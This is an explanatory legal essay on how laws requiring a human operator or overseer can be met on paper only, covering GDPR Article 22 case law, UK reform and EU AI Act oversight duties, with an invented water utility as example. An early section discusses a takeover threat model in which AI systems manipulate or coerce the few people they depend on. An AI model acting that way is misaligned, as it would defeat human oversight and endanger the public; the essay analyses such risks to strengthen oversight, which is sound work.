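# Legal definitions of a human operator, and how sign-off, remote work and AI direction can empty them

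## What is a human-operator rule, and how can it be met on paper only?

A human-operator rule is a legal requirement that a human make, oversee or carry out a given decision or operation. Some of these rules have nothing to do with artificial intelligence. For example, a nuclear reactor needs a licensed person at its controls, and the plans for a bridge need an engineer's seal. Other rules address software that makes or prepares decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) report that over forty government policies require some human involvement in algorithmic decisions.

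Writers on the subject usually call the person in such a process a "human in the loop". The phrase covers both a surgeon who steers a robotic arm and a clerk who confirms two hundred recommendations in a morning, which makes it easier to comply on paper only. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title word, by analogy with greenwashing, for the habit of mentioning a human to make a system sound safe. They also point out that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, left out systems in which a human played a role, which gave firms a reason to claim a human in the loop and explain no further.

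### Why laws keep people in automated processes

Lawmakers rarely say what they want the human to do, according to Crootof and colleagues, who list nine possible purposes. Some have little to do with better decisions, such as saving a job, slowing the machine down, or showing that somebody did something about automation. For infrastructure, the most important purposes are safety and accountability.

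Safety covers two hopes. One is that a person will catch the machine's mistakes. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that flagged people for fraud, charged them and began to take money from their wages with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these findings were wrong, and that 44% were still wrong when a human reviewer took part. The other hope is that a person will take over when the machine breaks down. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that as power and water operators add AI for forecasting and fault detection, nobody can be sure that the staff could still run the system without it unless they prove it.

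Accountability means that somebody answers for the result. Crootof and colleagues accept that a person can fairly be held responsible if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Without those, the person becomes what the researcher M.C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking blame that would otherwise fall on the people who designed, bought or installed the system.

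Dignity is a third ground, prominent in Europe. The argument is that letting a machine decide an important matter about a person treats that person as a data record. It is weak for a pumping station, because setting a pump's speed doesn't judge anyone. It would be stronger if the same utility let software choose whose supply to cut off.

Writing on AI risk adds a reason with no obvious counterpart in older law, which is that AI systems depend on people for electricity and hardware. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argued in a blog post that an AI system that killed everyone tomorrow would probably doom itself, because humans run the power plants and make replacement parts. The group added that graphics processors last about five to seven years, and that particular engineers hold much of the knowledge needed to make new ones. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts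 AI risk, made the same argument in January 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, writing that AI systems would have to be self-sufficient before wiping out humanity, "or else they would be taking themselves down with us."

Both texts are about forecasting, and neither proposes a statute. The argument is still relevant to human-operator rules, because a law that kept people in power stations and waterworks would deliberately prolong the dependence.

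Cotra herself raises the main objection, which is that AI systems might take control and keep it while still relying on humans for key physical tasks, by manipulating or coercing the people they needed. AI Impacts' answer was that the AI would have to win over everyone in the world with the relevant skills, which is much harder than persuading a chosen few. This answer becomes weaker as the number of people the AI needs falls. In a later conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guessed that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. She and Lee disagree in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* about how fast that number will fall, but Cotra worries about what happens when it reaches thousands or hundreds, because a few coerced people or willing defectors could then be enough. A human-operator rule would do little against this if it only required those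 few people to be present. They would also have to be able to notice that something was wrong and to stop work.

### Deciding, overseeing and operating

In a pumping station without automation, one person reads the gauge, chooses a pressure and turns the valve. Automation separates these jobs, so a lawmaker has to specify which ones a human must still do.

A human decider's judgment settles what happens, while a human overseer watches an automated system and can override or stop it, but need not run it. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish the two by asking what would happen if the person did nothing. The human is a "gate" if the system produces no result without their contribution, as when their approval is required. The human is a "switch" if the system goes ahead by default and they can only step in, as when they have a short window to veto. Baum and Laux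 treat this as a difference in kind, and for legal purposes they seem right, because the process stops if an approver falls asleep but continues if the person with the veto does. An older, influential scale of automation levels put the two arrangements on neighbouring steps, as if the second were only slightly more automated.

An operator is the person who works the controls. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates the people who do a task with an AI system from those who oversee it. In its hospital example, the radiologist who reads a brain scan with the help of software is doing the task, and a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses is overseeing it. An operator belongs to the first group. Drafters of older rules could assume that whoever worked the controls had also decided how to use them, but that assumption fails when software makes the decision.

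One person can hold several of these roles, but the roles can conflict. Baum and Laux note that someone who must act to keep a process going is poorly placed to view it critically. They also say that clicking "approve" on everything does not make a person an overseer. Such a person holds the decider's place in the chain but neither decides nor oversees.

### Five questions for a definition

Wilson and colleagues close with a short list of things to examine wherever humans and machines decide together: who is involved, where they are, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether it makes any difference. Adapted for someone drafting a statute, and with refusal added, the list becomes this:

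1. Who qualifies? The answer may be a licence, a course of training or just a job title.
2. Where must the person be? The choices run from the control panel itself to anywhere with a network connection.
3. What information does the person have, and how much time to use it?
4. What can the person refuse, and at what cost to themselves?
5. Does the process stop without them?

Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an individual overseer needs four things to be effective: the ability to change the outcome (causal power), a grasp of the relevant facts (epistemic access), self-control, and the intention to do the job properly (fitting intentions). The first two correspond to the questions about refusal and information. The other two are harder to write into law. A licence is evidence that someone was competent when they took the exam,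 but it doesn't show whether they are alert or care about the job during a night shift.

Whether the process stops without the person depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process, so this is harder to check than it looks. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. Only the lane change stops without the driver. The driver can reject the route but has no part in the braking, except perhaps by having adjusted its sensitivity beforehand. A statute that requires human control of "the vehicle" does not specify which of these functions the human must control.

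### A water utility with three ways to comply

Suppose a water utility has forty pumping stations. National law requires a qualified human operator to control the pumps at all times, but doesn't define any of those terms. The utility has installed an AI controller that sets the pumps by itself.

The utility is invented, but the controller is similar to products on sale. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* describes RLTune, software that runs on top of a plant's existing control system. It learns from past operating data, usually a year or two's worth, and then continuously adjusts chemical dosing, pumps and air blowers. The plant's staff keep manual control. One of RLCore's founders explains the appeal by saying that people have no time to sit at a terminal and change a dosing rate every five minutes.

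The utility's first option is to have an engineer approve what the controller proposes. Water Online (2026) describes a similar arrangement for slower work, in which a leak-detection agent finds an anomaly, looks up the pipe, checks which crew is free, drafts a work order and sends the manager a "Review & Approve" notification. A manager who gets a few of these a day can look into each one. But at one change every five minutes, a single pump setting at a single station produces 288 requests a day. An engineer facing that volume will very likely become a nominal operator, meaning a person who meets the legal definition but in practice approves whatever the machine proposes. She is licensed and no setting changes until she approves it, but she lacks the time to check each request, and her only view of the station comes from the software she is supposed to check. The utility could cut the volume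 by having her approve one plan each morning, which she might read properly, but the adjustments during the day would go ahead without her.

Under the second option, the utility contracts a desk in another country, where one person watches all forty stations on a screen. Rules on automated vehicles have the clearest vocabulary for this. BSI (2023), the British standards body, says remote driving includes any steering, braking or accelerating from beyond line of sight, and also watching the road in order to make an immediate, safety-critical intervention. A remote operator has that kind of direct control over equipment through a communications link. AVSC (2023), a US industry consortium on automated vehicles, describes a remote assistant's role as giving guidance, suggestions or recommendations without direct control, and BSI excludes immediate, safety-critical interventions from that role.

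The contract will call the person at the desk an operator. But the controller changes one setting at each of forty stations every five minutes, or one every seven and a half seconds on average, which is too fast for anyone to follow. The pumps keep running whether or not anyone is at the desk. The person there can answer alarms and perhaps give the controller a new target, which is a remote assistant's job.

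Remote work is not a problem in itself. Utility Magazine's *Unitywater transforms network with data integration technology* reports that an Australian utility monitors 16 sewage treatment plants from one control room, staffed around the clock, and answers their alarms from there. But that room is in the region it serves. RLCore's chief executive gives the example of a big football game, which will increase the load on the system. The local operator knows about the game, but the software has no information about it. A contractor abroad probably wouldn't know about it either. The contractor also cannot turn a valve by hand when the link fails, so the utility needs someone else as a fallback, and the rule as written does not require it to employ that person.

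The third option puts a technician on site. The controller calculates which valve to turn and how far, a voice in an earpiece tells the technician, and the technician turns it. The technician is an AI-directed worker, a person who carries out physical tasks that an AI system has chosen and specified. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect such work to spread before capable robots do, because it needs only better software and a phone with a camera and microphone. They roughly estimate that AI direction, together with better-run firms and more people moving into manual jobs, could raise physical output about tenfold. If they are even partly right, employers will have strong reasons to adopt AI direction whatever the law says about operators.

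Read literally, the rule fits the technician better than either of the others. The technician is in the right building, operating the valve by hand, and it doesn't move otherwise. But the technician has no part in the choice, and usually lacks the knowledge to judge it. An instruction to close a valve may be routine or may be the step that bursts a main, and it sounds the same through an earpiece either way. The technician can always physically refuse, and Lee hopes that people would not put up with being run this way. But a refusal needs a reason, and the technician has no independent reading of the pressure on the other side of the valve. This is also the arrangement in Cotra's objection, where an AI system still depends on human hands and directs what they do.

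## When does a human signature count as a human decision under data protection law?

Courts and data protection regulators have dealt for years with people who approve whatever a machine proposes. Banks, recruitment firms and ride-hailing companies have employees in the same position as the engineer at the invented water utility, who gets 288 requests a day from a single pump. Some people affected by such approvals have argued in court that no human really decided anything. In the EU, that argument depends on the word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR.

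### The word "solely"

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things like a person's work performance, finances or health. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that this right is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

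Under the exceptions in paragraph 2, an organisation may fully automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Paragraph 3 says that an organisation relying on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Paragraph 4 bars most of these decisions if they are based on sensitive data, such as data on health or religion.

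Paragraph 3 of Article 22 provides for human intervention after an automated decision, and only if the person affected asks for it. A bank that lets rejected customers appeal to an employee has provided this safeguard, but its original refusals were still automated. For a decision to fall outside Article 22, a human has to be involved before it takes effect.

Organisations have good reason to want a signature to count as a human decision, because paying an employee to click "approve" costs little compared with what Article 22 would otherwise require. If a person took a real part in the decision, the organisation doesn't need any of the three exceptions in Article 22, and paragraphs 3 and 4 don't apply. It also avoids the special duty under Articles 13 to 15 to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved". The rest of the GDPR still applies, so the organisation needs a legal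 basis for using the data and has to keep it accurate.

The GDPR's recital 71, part of the explanatory text that comes before the articles, gives two examples of what Article 22 covers: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment "without any human intervention". On a literal reading of that phrase, almost any employee's involvement would take a decision outside Article 22, even if a recruiter only clicked once to reject two hundred applicants.

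### The regulators' answer to token involvement

European regulators rejected the literal reading early on. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of national data protection authorities that the European Data Protection Board has since replaced, revised its guidelines on automated decisions in February 2018. Under these guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight must be more than a token gesture. The person doing it needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The Working Party also told organisations to record in their data protection impact assessments how far humans take part and at what stage.

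This is the origin of the test of meaningful human involvement, which is whether a person had real influence on a decision before it took effect. Of the five questions for a definition, the guidelines deal with who qualifies, what information the person has and what they can refuse. They cover time in much less detail. A competent employee with full authority and easy access to every relevant document can still have only forty seconds per case.

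In July 2025, the Dutch data protection authority published guidance that covers reviewers' working conditions. The authority asks organisations to examine the people who review decisions, the technology and its design, the work process and governance. Time pressure or a confusing screen can make an intervention symbolic even if the reviewer's job description gives them all the authority they need. This makes the employer responsible for those conditions, which seems right because reviewers rarely choose their own caseload.

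Guidelines do not bind courts, however. In 2023, two courts had to decide what "solely" required in disputes where a human was involved between the software's output and its effect on a person, and they treated the human's role very differently.

### SCHUFA: when the score is already the decision

SCHUFA, a German company, gives lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a woman, OQ, a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

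The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

The Wiesbaden court had pointed out that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, because it had decided nothing. The lender might owe her one but could not provide it, because lenders generally do not know how SCHUFA arrives at a score. The CJEU agreed and added that such a narrow reading would create a risk of circumventing Article 22.

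The CJEU then went through the three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU read the term broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. On the effects, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. It concluded that where a lender "draws strongly" on the score, establishing the score is itself a decision under Article 22. SCHUFA may therefore produce it only under one of the three exceptions.

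The CJEU placed the decision before the lender's staff had handled the file, and did not examine what they did. On this reasoning, a score that almost always led to refusal would fall under Article 22 even if a conscientious loan officer had full authority to approve the loan.

This ruling is a strong answer to compliance that exists only on paper, but it rests on limited facts. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for constitutional law scholarship, notes that it was not obvious that a score is a decision, and that the CJEU settled the point using the referring court's description of how lenders behave. The judgment sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. A lender that wants to stay outside the ruling can argue that its staff also weigh other factors, and a court would then need evidence of how often they depart from the score.

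That evidence can be hard to interpret. Suppose reviewers accept a system's recommendation in 97 out of 100 cases, so their override rate, the share of recommendations they change or reject, is 3%. They may be approving almost everything and reversing the odd case at random, or the system may have made three mistakes and they caught all of them. A test based on how closely the outcome follows the score would probably treat careless and careful reviewers alike. That is defensible in data protection law, since OQ has the same interest in knowing how SCHUFA scored her whether or not the loan officer was diligent. But the test would not be enough for a regulator trying to tell a capable operator from a nominal one.

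The CJEU also based its reasoning on a situation with three parties. When one company runs the software and employs the reviewer, it holds all the information, so the gap that concerned the Wiesbaden court doesn't arise in the same form. A court could still apply the "draws strongly" test there, but it isn't bound to, and it may have to examine the reviewers themselves.

### Uber: what the reviewers in Kraków did

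The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had done that eight months earlier, in rulings of 4 April 2023. Uber had told some drivers that it was deactivating their accounts for fraud. The drivers could no longer work through the app and lost a significant part of their income, according to a case summary in WageIndicator's *April 2023*, part of a labour law database.

The drivers asked Uber for the data and reasoning behind their dismissals. As in OQ's case, their right to an explanation of the logic depended on whether Article 22 applied, so the judges had to establish whether staff or software had dismissed them. Uber argued that the dismissals were human decisions because staff at its office in Kraków, Poland, reviewed the cases after its software picked up signs of fraud.

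That argument had worked in the lower court. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe three judgments that the Amsterdam District Court gave in March 2021, two on Uber and one on Ola, a similar app. On the Uber deactivations, the court accepted that staff had made the decisions, and the drivers lost on that point. But it ordered Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision, which was, according to the paper, the first time a Dutch court had recognised such a right.

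The appeal court disagreed, finding that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber had not proved what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and nobody from the company had spoken to the drivers in person before dismissing them. Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, notes that the court also refused to let Uber cite trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions.

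The two courts heard about the same staff doing the same work, so the difference seems to lie mainly in how much each expected Uber to prove. This matters because Uber can know how long somebody in Kraków looked at the file, what was on the screen, and whether that person had ever cleared anyone the software had flagged, but a dismissed driver cannot. If drivers had to prove that a review was empty, courts would accept most empty reviews. The appeal court's approach is in keeping with Article 5(2) of the GDPR, which requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies with the basic principles of data protection. A company that has to prove its review was real needs records, and it will often have none if it never expected anyone to ask.

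*Uber judgment*, a note by the law firm BDK Advokati, presents the ruling as a guide to what genuine involvement must include. Qualified reviewers and some contact with the driver would clearly have helped Uber. Figures on how many flagged drivers the team had cleared would also have helped, although they would raise the same problem of interpretation as the 97 loan cases. Using reviewers in another country did not in itself breach Article 22, which has no rule about where reviewers must be located.

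The ruling was a limited remedy because it gave the drivers only what they had asked for, a right to information, and it did not end the dispute. According to Eurofound's update, a court ruled in October 2023 that Uber had failed to do what it had been ordered to do.

### The UK puts the test into statute

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, these took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively. Article 22A, as quoted by the ICO, the UK regulator, treats a decision as solely automated when there was "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Regulators had previously proposed this as an interpretation of the disputed word "solely", and it is now the statutory test.

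The statute leaves "meaningful" largely to that regulator, whose full name is the Information Commissioner's Office. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, the regulator lists what the human should do or have:

- review the decision at a point where the review can really affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
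- have enough training and the right qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors on which the decision is based.

The list is not exhaustive, and the ICO expects reviewers to meet it every time they make a decision about someone. The ICO also expects the organisation to record how the human was involved, and Uber lacked roughly this kind of record.

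The ICO says the human has to act before the organisation applies the decision to a person, while the result can still be changed. People who designed or built the system do not count, because they finished their work before any particular case came up. A clerk who only types in the data does not count either. In one example that the ICO treats as solely automated, a bank's software decides whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and an employee looks at a case only if the customer complains.

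The ICO's conclusion that spot checks also fail follows from the law's protection of each person individually. If an employee examines one decision in twenty, no human has looked at the decisions about the other nineteen people, who have the same protection.

Applying the ICO's position unchanged to a pumping station would be a mistake. Someone who carefully studies fifteen of the day's 288 settings may discover that the controller is misreading a sensor, a fault that someone glancing at all 288 may miss. Sampling is a reasonable way to find faults in a system that makes thousands of similar choices, even though it leaves most of them unchecked. An infrastructure rule copied from the ICO's position could require a person to review every setting, a workload that produces operators in name only.

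The ICO's example of meaningful human involvement is less demanding than its criteria. In the example, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO doesn't say whether the manager asked the employee for a reason, or has ever decided against a warning. A manager who spent ten seconds on each flag could fit this description. Organisations that want to do the minimum will probably follow the example rather than the criteria.

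All of this comes from draft guidance. The ICO opened a consultation on it on 31 March 2026, and Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* gives 29 May as the closing date, with final guidance to follow. The text was still marked as a draft in June, and no final version appears to have been published by early December. The ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently, so the details may yet change.

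The UK has also reduced the consequences of failing the test. Erskine-Fox describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. Fully automated decisions with significant effects are now generally lawful, with two main restrictions: the law limits decisions that use sensitive data, and organisations cannot rely on "recognised legitimate interest", a list of purposes approved in advance. Otherwise, organisations must provide safeguards, which include telling people about the decision and giving them access to a human if they ask.

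This changes the incentive to invent a reviewer. Under the old rule, admitting that a decision was automated could make it unlawful. Now a firm can admit it and provide the safeguards, which may cost less than paying a team of people to click "approve". Using fewer sham reviewers would make firms more honest about automation, but whether the people affected are better off depends on how many of them ask for a human and what that human does.

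### The EU's own proposal to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission proposed something similar in November 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Its version of Article 22 would have opened by stating when an organisation may use fully automated decisions, instead of the person's right not to face them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

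The practical change concerned the contract exception, which an organisation can currently use only if full automation is "necessary". A customer can object that it isn't necessary if an employee could do the job. The Commission wanted the exception to apply even where a human could have taken the decision. Most lenders and employers deal with people through contracts, so such a broad exception could make it matter much less whether a decision was "solely" automated.

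The member states, meeting in the Council of the EU, first removed the change to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a February compromise text that appeared to leave the article's structure alone. A narrower amendment returned in April. According to the Council's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the new text kept the prohibition and its basis in individual rights, but a recital clarified that "necessary for a contract" does not mean that only a machine could take the decision. The Council's presidency revised the text again in May and kept that approach.

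On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed on their negotiating position. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, concentrates on personal data, AI training and cookies, the more contested subjects. Negotiations with the European Parliament can start once it has its own position, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that this should happen in February. Until the two sides agree, the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment apply.

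None of these drafts would lower the standard for human involvement. An organisation that claims a person made the decision would still have to show real involvement. But if the contract exception becomes easier to use, fewer organisations will need to make that claim, and courts may get fewer chances to explain what real involvement is.

### Decisions about people, and commands to valves

If the water utility's engineer had to meet the ICO's criteria, she would do well on training, authority and timing but fail on the data, because she has no time to check each request. A court taking the Amsterdam approach would ask the utility for proof that her approvals were more than symbolic, and the utility would struggle to find any.

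But no court would reach that point under Article 22, because the GDPR covers personal data and the pressure in a water main is not information about an identifiable person. Article 22 also requires a decision about somebody. The ICO describes such a decision as one that evaluates or analyses personal information, and the CJEU explained the article by the risks of software that assesses people's finances, health or behaviour. A command to close a valve or open a breaker in a substation does not assess anyone. Article 22 would not apply even if closing the valve left a hospital without water and harmed patients far more than a refused loan would.

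Article 22 could apply to other parts of the utility's business. Software that decides which households to disconnect for unpaid bills is making decisions about people, and the ICO lists access to essential services among the things that make a decision significant. Power shortages are harder to classify. A grid company that cuts off districts in turn on a fixed rota isn't judging anyone, but if its software picked individual homes by analysing their smart meter data, residents could plausibly argue that Article 22 applied.

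The technician who turns valves on instructions from an earpiece may also have rights under data protection law, but as a worker. The ICO's examples of solely automated decisions include an algorithm that sets a factory worker's pay for each shift from predictions about productivity. In a collective claim listed by Rechtspraak, the website of the Dutch courts, the foundation WIE International argues that Uber breaches Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human intervention. If that claim succeeds, an AI-directed worker in Europe might be able to challenge how a system allocates shifts and pay, but that would not help the technician find out why the system gave the instruction to close the valve.

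## What must the human overseer be able to do under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act may apply to a system that controls the pressure in a water main, which Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover, because the Act regulates some of the AI systems that run infrastructure as well as systems that assess people. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, Article 14 requires human oversight, and Article 26 lists the duties of the organisations that use them. Both texts are in the EU's online guide to the Act, as the European Commission's *Article 14* and *Article 26*.

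Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. In the invented example, the company that makes the pump controller is the provider and the water utility is the deployer. EU lawmakers postponed the oversight rules in 2026, so neither has to comply until 2 December 2027, when the rules start to apply to infrastructure.

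### Article 14, from the design to the stop button

Under paragraph 1, providers must design high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. A regulator could rely on that word to find a design inadequate. A controller whose display showed only yesterday's pump settings would surely fail the requirement, however well trained the person using it was.

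Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This includes risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and the Act defines such misuse to include misuse that results from foreseeable human behaviour. A regulator could use this against a provider whose product turns people into nominal operators. If the instructions tell an engineer to check every proposal and the system sends her hundreds a day, the provider can easily foresee that she will stop reading them.

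Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build these measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a pump controller might have a built-in pressure limit that it cannot exceed, or it might come with a manual telling the utility to have someone watch the pressure. The built-in limit still works when nobody is paying attention.

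Paragraph 4 lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do. The provider has to deliver the system in such a way that they can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
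- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Sterz, Baum and colleagues set four conditions for effective oversight, and the list covers two of them well. Understanding the system and interpreting its output give the overseer a grasp of the facts, and the powers to override and stop it give them influence over the outcome. The item on automation bias partly covers a third condition, self-control, but it requires only that people be aware of the bias, and experiments are needed to tell whether awareness changes what reviewers do. The list doesn't cover the fourth condition, that the overseer intends to do the job properly.

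The stop button is also less simple for a waterworks than for a factory robot, because halting every pump would cut off the supply. The safe state may be to run the pumps on a fixed schedule or under the plant's older control system. The provider has to work out which of these is safe, and somebody at the utility then has to run the stations that way.

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces in camera footage. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. In Baum and Laux's terms, these two people are a gate because their approval is required, whereas the rest of Article 14 also accepts a switch, a person who can only step in. This is the most precisely drafted rule in the article, but it has a wide exception.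 EU or national law can waive the double check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone losing their liberty.

### What the deployer has to add

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". The Act doesn't define any of these terms. A recital mentions an adequate level of AI literacy, but a person can have that without knowing the field in which the AI is used, such as water supply. "Support" is the most open to interpretation of the four, and probably the best basis for arguing that an overseer needs enough time and colleagues.

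Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must report it and suspend use. The logs could become important evidence. Uber lost in Amsterdam partly because it could not prove what its reviewers had contributed. A log of how long each approval took would help settle such disputes.

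The EU AI Act does not clearly require deployers to use human oversight at all. Krzysztof Wojdyło, a lawyer writing in In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, points out that Article 14 requires providers to build systems that people can oversee, while Article 26(2) could be read as covering only who should do the overseeing if the deployer chooses to have any. The Act contains no plain sentence requiring effective human oversight throughout a system's use, which Wojdyło calls "an essential defect".

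He nevertheless concludes that the duty exists. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, those instructions must describe the oversight measures, and the recitals treat oversight as necessary for safety. In its non-binding summary of Article 26, the European Commission also says that deployers must use these systems "with competent human oversight". His reading seems the better one, since a duty to assign oversight makes little sense if the deployer can choose to have none. But it leaves a gap where the provider's instructions are poor.

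One of Wojdyło's supporting arguments is weaker for utilities. He notes that Article 27 requires some deployers to describe their oversight measures in a fundamental rights impact assessment, which implies that they must have such measures. But that requirement excludes AI used in specified critical infrastructure, as the law firm Taylor Wessing notes in its summary of deployers' obligations.

### What the two articles leave out

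Neither article has a rule on where the overseer must be. Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee the system while it is in use, so an overseer in another country can meet it for as long as the connection works. If the connection fails, the overseer can no longer monitor or stop the system, so a regulator could reasonably expect the system to go into a safe state by itself. That expectation would follow from the stop requirement and would apply equally to a nearby control room.

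The Act does not limit how many systems one person may oversee. One overseer may have one pumping station or four hundred, provided that a regulator still accepts the oversight as effective. Article 26(3) makes a limit harder to infer, because it leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures.

The articles set no minimum review time either. But an overseer who must be able to interpret an output, and to reject it "in any particular situation", needs some time to do so. Wojdyło applies this reasoning to software that monitors several thousand students during an exam and removes those it suspects of cheating. Because a removed student loses the chance to take the exam, he argues that a person needs enough time to examine each case before the removal. That is one lawyer's interpretation, however, and a deployer who allowed ten seconds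 per case would not breach any stated minimum.

Articles 14 and 26 also do not require anyone to be able to run the equipment by hand. A water utility might have to suspend its AI controller at short notice because the controller presents a risk, and it could comply with both articles without employing anyone who knows how to set the pumps. National water law can impose that requirement, since Article 26(3) leaves other legal obligations intact.

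Article 14(4) also qualifies all five abilities with the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider must enable people to oversee the system as far as that suits the case. A provider that supplies clear displays, a good manual and a working stop button has probably met this duty, even if the overseer never uses any of them.

### Too vague, or flexible for good reason?

In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Andrews quotes Johannes Walter of ZEW, a German economic research institute, who warns that too many people see oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a human is looking at it. Walter adds that training isn't a sure remedy. Judges, for example, are well trained in judging, but there is little research on what would improve their use of AI advice. Andrews also quotes Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher at the Université Grenoble Alpes, who suggests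 that organisations look to the GDPR, which already has a test of meaningful involvement.

Like the UK regulator's criteria, Kutterer's suggestion works well for decisions about people but less well for controlling pumps. Article 14 does not require a person to consider every output, which is one of the better arguments for its loose wording.

Another argument is that the same article has to fit very different systems. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, illustrates this in a non-binding guide with a system that grants public aid and a smart insulin pump. A caseworker could spend an hour on each application, but requiring a doctor to spend an hour on every adjustment to an insulin dose would make the pump useless. AESIA accepts that human intervention in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable, and asks for a human presence "at some point in the process". Where people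 can oversee less, it expects more checks and stronger governance to compensate.

Compensation is a sensible idea, but "at some point in the process" is a very weak requirement, because the utility's engineer, the person at the foreign desk and the technician with the earpiece are all present at some point.

Wojdyło takes a position between the two camps. He distinguishes three roles: a human in the loop, who takes part in each decision; a human on the loop, who monitors an automated process; and a human in command, who decides whether and how to use the system without following individual decisions. In his view, the Act requires a human in the loop only in special cases, such as biometric identification. In other cases, a human on the loop is normally enough, and that person may sometimes check only some outputs, after the event.

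He makes an exception for irreversible outputs. Overriding these after they take effect is useless, so the overseer must be able to examine each one beforehand. He admits that this may be very difficult for systems that manage critical infrastructure, but he would rather slow them down than relax the requirement.

A water utility would do better to separate its commands by the damage they can do than only to slow them down. Even at one change an hour per station instead of one every five minutes, forty stations would produce 320 changes in an eight-hour shift, leaving one person ninety seconds for each. An engineer can correct a slightly inefficient pump speed later, but not a pressure surge that bursts a main. If only commands with a real risk of lasting damage waited for approval, the engineer might have a handful a day and could study them properly. Article 14 permits this arrangement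 but does not require it.

Flexible wording is therefore defensible in a law that covers uses as different as exams and insulin. It is less defensible in rules for a single sector, where a regulator knows the equipment and could set numerical requirements.

### The standard that is meant to supply the detail

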